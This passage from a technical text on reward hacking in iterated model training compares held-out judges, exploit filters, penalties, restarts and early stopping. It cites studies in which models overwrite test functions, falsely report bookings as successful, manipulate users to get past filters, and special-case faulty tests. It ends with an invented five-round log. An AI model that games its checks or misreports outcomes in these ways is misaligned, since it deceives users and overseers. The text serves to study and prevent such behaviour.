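Developers can also combine several judges by averaging their scores or taking the lowest. If they take the lowest, an exploit has to score well with every judge. If three judges each miss 20% of false claims independently, only 0.8% get past all three, but if they all miss the same claims, 20% do. Judges trained on the same raters' choices are likely to make the same mistakes. Using several judges also takes more compute, because each one has to score every trajectory.

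### Keeping one judge out of training

A *held-out judge* scores the policy but has no influence on what enters the training data. The PPO runs by Xu and colleagues show why this is useful. PPO without a penalty maximizes the training judge's score, so a developer with only that score would have seen steady progress. But the held-out judge preferred the human summary more than 90% of the time.

For this to work, the held-out judge must detect exploits that the training judge misses. A second copy of the same model with a different prompt may miss them too. In the bargaining game, a program that compares both players' reports would be a good choice because it uses evidence that the training judge ignores.

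A held-out judge becomes less independent each time developers use it to make a choice. If 20 checkpoints are equally good and the held-out score has a random error of about 0.2 points, the highest-scoring checkpoint will look about 0.37 points better than it is. Developers who choose checkpoints this way need to evaluate the final result another way, such as with a small set of human ratings.

### Capping, filtering and reading the selected trajectories

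Developers can cap any one strategy's share of the training set. Suppose they cap every closing strategy in the bargaining game at 5% and use best-of-16. An ideal learner would then make false claims in at most 5% of games, however many rounds it trained for. Without further rules, 56% of the winning attempts in the next round would contain a false claim, so developers would have to replace most of them with the best honest attempt from the same group.

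A per-strategy cap works even if nobody knows that the strategy is an exploit. But it limits a useful new skill just as much, and it depends on sorting trajectories into strategies correctly. If false claims about hats and false claims about books count as two strategies, together they can reach 10%. The experiments described here use caps per problem but not per strategy.

If developers know what the exploit looks like, they can filter it out. Under best-of-16, a filter has to catch more than 15 of every 16 false claims to stop them from spreading, because each one that gets through tends to score highest among its 16 samples.

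*Steering RL Training* tested filters on programming tasks with a loophole that let the model overwrite the function used to test its code. Qwen3-4B exploited the loophole, or tried to, in 0.09% of its answers before training. After 200 steps of GRPO, it succeeded in about 79%. The paper compared two uses of a monitor that flags exploits. *Screening* excludes flagged answers from training, while a *penalty* keeps them but lowers their reward.

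Screening with a perfect monitor still left an exploit rate of 0.9%, which was rising slowly during training, while penalties kept the rate near zero. The monitor flagged only answers whose code failed the real tests, so answers that solved the problem but also overwrote the test function stayed in the data. A better filter would remove every answer that overwrites the tests, whether or not its code passes the real ones. In the bargaining game, it would remove any report of a deal that the partner had not yet accepted, even if a deal followed.

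A different problem arose when a monitor wrongly flagged many good answers, because the few exploits it missed then made up a large share of what remained. Suppose there are 100 good answers and 10 exploits. A filter that removes 80% of the exploits and no good answers lowers the exploits' share from 9% to 2%. If it also removes 80% of the good answers, exploits still make up 9%.

With a language model as the monitor, the exploit became widespread in two of three screening runs, but penalties still protected against it. Across all monitors, exploit rates rose above 20% in four screening runs and one penalty run. Penalties slightly lowered coding accuracy, because the model also learned to avoid harmless features of wrongly flagged answers. The monitor's accuracy fell by about 16 points during the runs in which exploits became widespread. In one of those runs, the model's answers became much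 longer, and this monitor was worse at judging long answers.

Screening out flagged trajectories resembles filtering in rejection sampling, while penalizing them resembles using them as rejected examples in DPO or KTO. The results fit the earlier argument that a judge that catches only some exploits helps DPO more than it helps rejection sampling.

Another kind of filter selects trajectories based on why they scored well. *IR3* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compares a trained model's answers with the original model's to reconstruct what training rewarded. It then breaks this reconstructed score into features and finds the ones that are unusually strong in known exploits. One of its repairs fine-tunes the model on its own answers that score highly for other reasons, which is close to rejection sampling with a corrected judge. The method identified the responsible features with over 90%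 precision and kept the model's other abilities within 3% of their earlier level. It needs existing examples of an exploit, so it can't reveal a new kind.

That requires someone to read trajectories, and it matters which ones. In the best-of-16 example, false claims make up 0.1% of all attempts in the first round but 1.6% of the selected ones. A person who reads 50 random attempts has a 5% chance of seeing a false claim, compared with 55% for 50 drawn at random from the selected attempts. Reading the highest-scoring attempts is better still, because a false claim always scores 10. The reader also needs the full record, since in the booking experiment the conversation alone would not show that the tool had failed.

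### When filtering backfires

Williams and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations from the data in their experiments with simulated users. They tried a general instruction to flag harmful behaviour, a longer set of principles, and a five-point harm scale. They also tried using the flagged conversations as negative examples for KTO instead of discarding them. Filtering often reduced harmful behaviour, but no version was best overall, and combining versions did not always combine their benefits.

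In the booking setting, the filter stopped the model from falsely reporting success. Instead, the model learned to talk users out of booking, for example by questioning whether they wanted to travel in such weather. This got past the filter and avoided the low rating for admitting that the booking had failed, and it was harder to recognise as harmful.

Suppose false reports pass selection 90% of the time, discouraging the user passes 60%, and admitting the failure passes 20%. Without a filter, false reports spread fastest and crowd out the other two. If a filter removes them, the odds of discouraging the user relative to admitting the failure still triple every round under the growth formula. If the model discouraged the user in 0.1% of conversations at the start, it would do so in 42% after six rounds.

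In the therapy and politics settings, the filter removed much of the harmful material, but the model still learned to behave harmfully. It had trained only on borderline conversations that passed the filter. This may be the same gradual growth described earlier.

Filtering can fail even when every remaining answer is honest. *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* used programming problems in which one of the visible tests was wrong, so a model could pass every test only by writing a special case for the wrong one. When told to pass the tests even if this required special cases, GPT-4o-mini wrote them in 28% of its answers. A language model then filtered out the answers with special cases, and a researcher removed two or three that it had missed. The final dataset had 146 examples, all of them honest solutions.

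They fine-tuned the model on these examples without the instruction to pass the tests. The model then wrote special cases significantly more often than before on new problems of the same kind. The rate fell when they kept the instruction in the training data.

The likely cause is the reasoning that came with the honest answers. Half of it mentioned the tests, and 32% included an intention to pass them. With the instruction removed, the model was learning to think about passing the tests without being asked. The researchers did not test this explanation by training on the answers alone. The effect also depended on the starting model. GPT-4.1, which already wrote special cases often, wrote fewer after the same training, but still more than when the instruction was kept.

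Ordinary rejection sampling should avoid this problem because it uses the same prompt for generating and training. The problem arises when developers add an instruction to get higher-scoring attempts and remove it before fine-tuning. Filtering the reasoning as well might help, but it could also favour trajectories in which the model does not state its intentions.

In *inoculation prompting*, developers include an instruction that permits the exploit during training and remove that instruction afterwards, hoping that the model will use the exploit only when it has permission. In *Steering RL Training*, this gave modest protection that varied greatly between runs, and some models still learned the exploit almost completely.

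In *When and How Human Curation Backfires*, Zhang and colleagues analyse two models that train on a mixture of real data, their own outputs and each other's outputs. Selecting more of the data by human preference brings a single isolated model closer to those preferences, but when two models learn from each other, the other model's response can reverse the effect.

For example, suppose people select summaries from model A that are both accurate and short. Their choices directly raise accuracy by 1 unit and reduce length by 1 unit. Model B learns from the shorter summaries and in turn shortens A's by another half unit in the next round, a quarter unit in the round after, and so on, so the total reduction approaches 2 units. If B's influence also lowers A's accuracy by 0.6 units for each unit of length lost, accuracy ends 0.2 units lower than it began.

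Zhang and colleagues studied two image generators, one selected for warm colours and the other for cool ones. Raising the curated share of the first model's training data from 50% to 60% helped when no more than 30% of the model-generated data came from the other model, but when more than 30% did, the same increase moved the first model away from warm colours.

The theory's prediction that selection by people can backfire applies when developers pool training data from several models that are all still learning, not when a model plays only copies of itself. Developers who pool data can reduce the risk by recording where each trajectory came from and limiting the share from other models. As with a single model, enough real data also stabilizes the loop, which limits both how much curation can help and how much it can harm.

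### Restarting, mixing data and stopping early

Restarting the policy each round was the most reliable choice in the experiment by Wolf and colleagues. When each round continued from the latest policy, the policy over-optimised again in the second round and did not recover. Its average true score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds, even though the judge had improved. Starting from a blend of older and newer weights gave steady gains, but the runs that had over-optimised most still did not recover. However, a restarted policy has to relearn everything in each round, which limits how far it can improve.

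Continuing also changed the reference model for the KL penalty, which complicates the comparison, as it did in the DPO experiment where restarting mostly stopped traits from growing. But the penalty here was so small that a KL divergence of 200 nats lowered the reward by only 0.02 points, so the difference probably came mostly from the restart itself.

With PPO, the restarted policy writes its own answers and the new judge scores them, so old exploits return only if the policy finds them again. Restarting helps less in rejection sampling, where the latest policy still writes the training data, and in DPO when the preferred answers contain the exploit. Developers need to remove exploits from the data or correct the judge before a restart can help much. They could also generate the data with the original model, but they would then lose the gains from earlier rounds.

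Mixing in other data can slow an exploit, but according to the theory described earlier, the share must be very large. Williams and colleagues added standard safety data to every round of KTO, and even when it made up 75% of the training data, harmful behaviour in the therapy setting fell only slightly. This is expected, because an exploit that gains a factor of 16 from selection would still gain a factor of 4 at that share. The safety data also came from different conversations, so the model could learn to behave well in those and badly in therapy. Its scores on tests of sycophancy and toxic language improved, though, which could convince developers that the problem was solved.

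Penalizing distance from a fixed reference model limits new skills as well as exploits, if the penalty is strong enough to have an effect. In the PPO runs by Xu and colleagues, the KL penalty that prevented the collapse kept the policy trained on the ordinary judge within 9.2 nats of the original model, compared with 192.6 without the penalty. But distance alone is a poor warning sign, because the policy trained on the pessimistic judge did equally well at 114 nats.

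The simplest option is to stop the loop before real performance falls. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun et al., 2025) proves that as N increases in best-of-N, true quality either moves in one direction throughout or reverses exactly once. Ideal repeated best-of-N is equivalent to selecting once with a much larger N, so the result extends to an ideal loop with an unchanged judge. Once real performance in such a loop has risen and then started to fall, more rounds will not restore it.

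HedgeTune finds the turning point, but it needs true scores for some of the outputs. Training in separate rounds also makes the turning point easy to miss. With best-of-16, the effective number of attempts rises from 16 to 256 to 4,096 over three rounds, so the best stopping point may lie between two rounds. Best-of-4 takes smaller steps and gives developers twice as many checkpoints to test, but it requires more rounds of fine-tuning.

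### A worked log of five rounds

In this invented log, a model plays the bargaining game against a copy of itself, and the training judge accepts each player's report of the outcome as true. Each round has 1,000 trajectories, and the odds of a false claim grow 4.5-fold per round, as in the earlier threshold example. Honest play improves at first and then levels off.

The held-out judge compares both players' reports and gives false claims a score of 0. It also scores games with an unfamiliar partner from another model family. Diversity is the number of different sequences of offers in 100 games. The last column shows how many false claims a person counted in 50 of the highest-scoring trajectories.

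| Round | Training score | Held-out judge | Unfamiliar partner | Diversity | False claims found by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 4.0 | 4.0 | 3.5 | 61 | 1 |
| 1 | 4.9 | 4.9 | 4.2 | 57 | 4 |
| 2 | 5.7 | 5.5 | 4.6 | 52 | 14 |
| 3 | 6.4 | 5.6 | 4.5 | 46 | 31 |
| 4 | 7.4 | 4.5 | 3.4 | 34 | 44 |
| 5 | 8.7 | 2.2 | 1.6 | 18 | 49 |
| **First clear warning** | None | Round 3 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 1 |

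Reading the top-scoring trajectories by hand gives the earliest warning of drift. One false claim before training could be a slip, but four among the best 50 trajectories of round 1 suggest that the judge is rewarding them. At that point, false claims appear in less than 0.5% of all games and have no visible effect on any average.

The warning in round 3 is the gap between the training score and the held-out score, which is still rising. The gap is 0.2 points in round 2, which could be noise, and 0.8 in round 3. The score with an unfamiliar partner also stops rising in round 3. Diversity declines from the start, as it would if the model were only dropping bad strategies, so only the sharper fall in round 4 stands out. The training score rises throughout, but its gains shrink until round 3 and then grow again as false claims become dominant.

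A developer who stopped at the best held-out score would release the model from round 3, which makes a false claim in about one game in 12. If the developer instead acted on the four false claims in round 1, they could correct the training judge, rescore that round's trajectories and restart from the original model, losing only one round of training.
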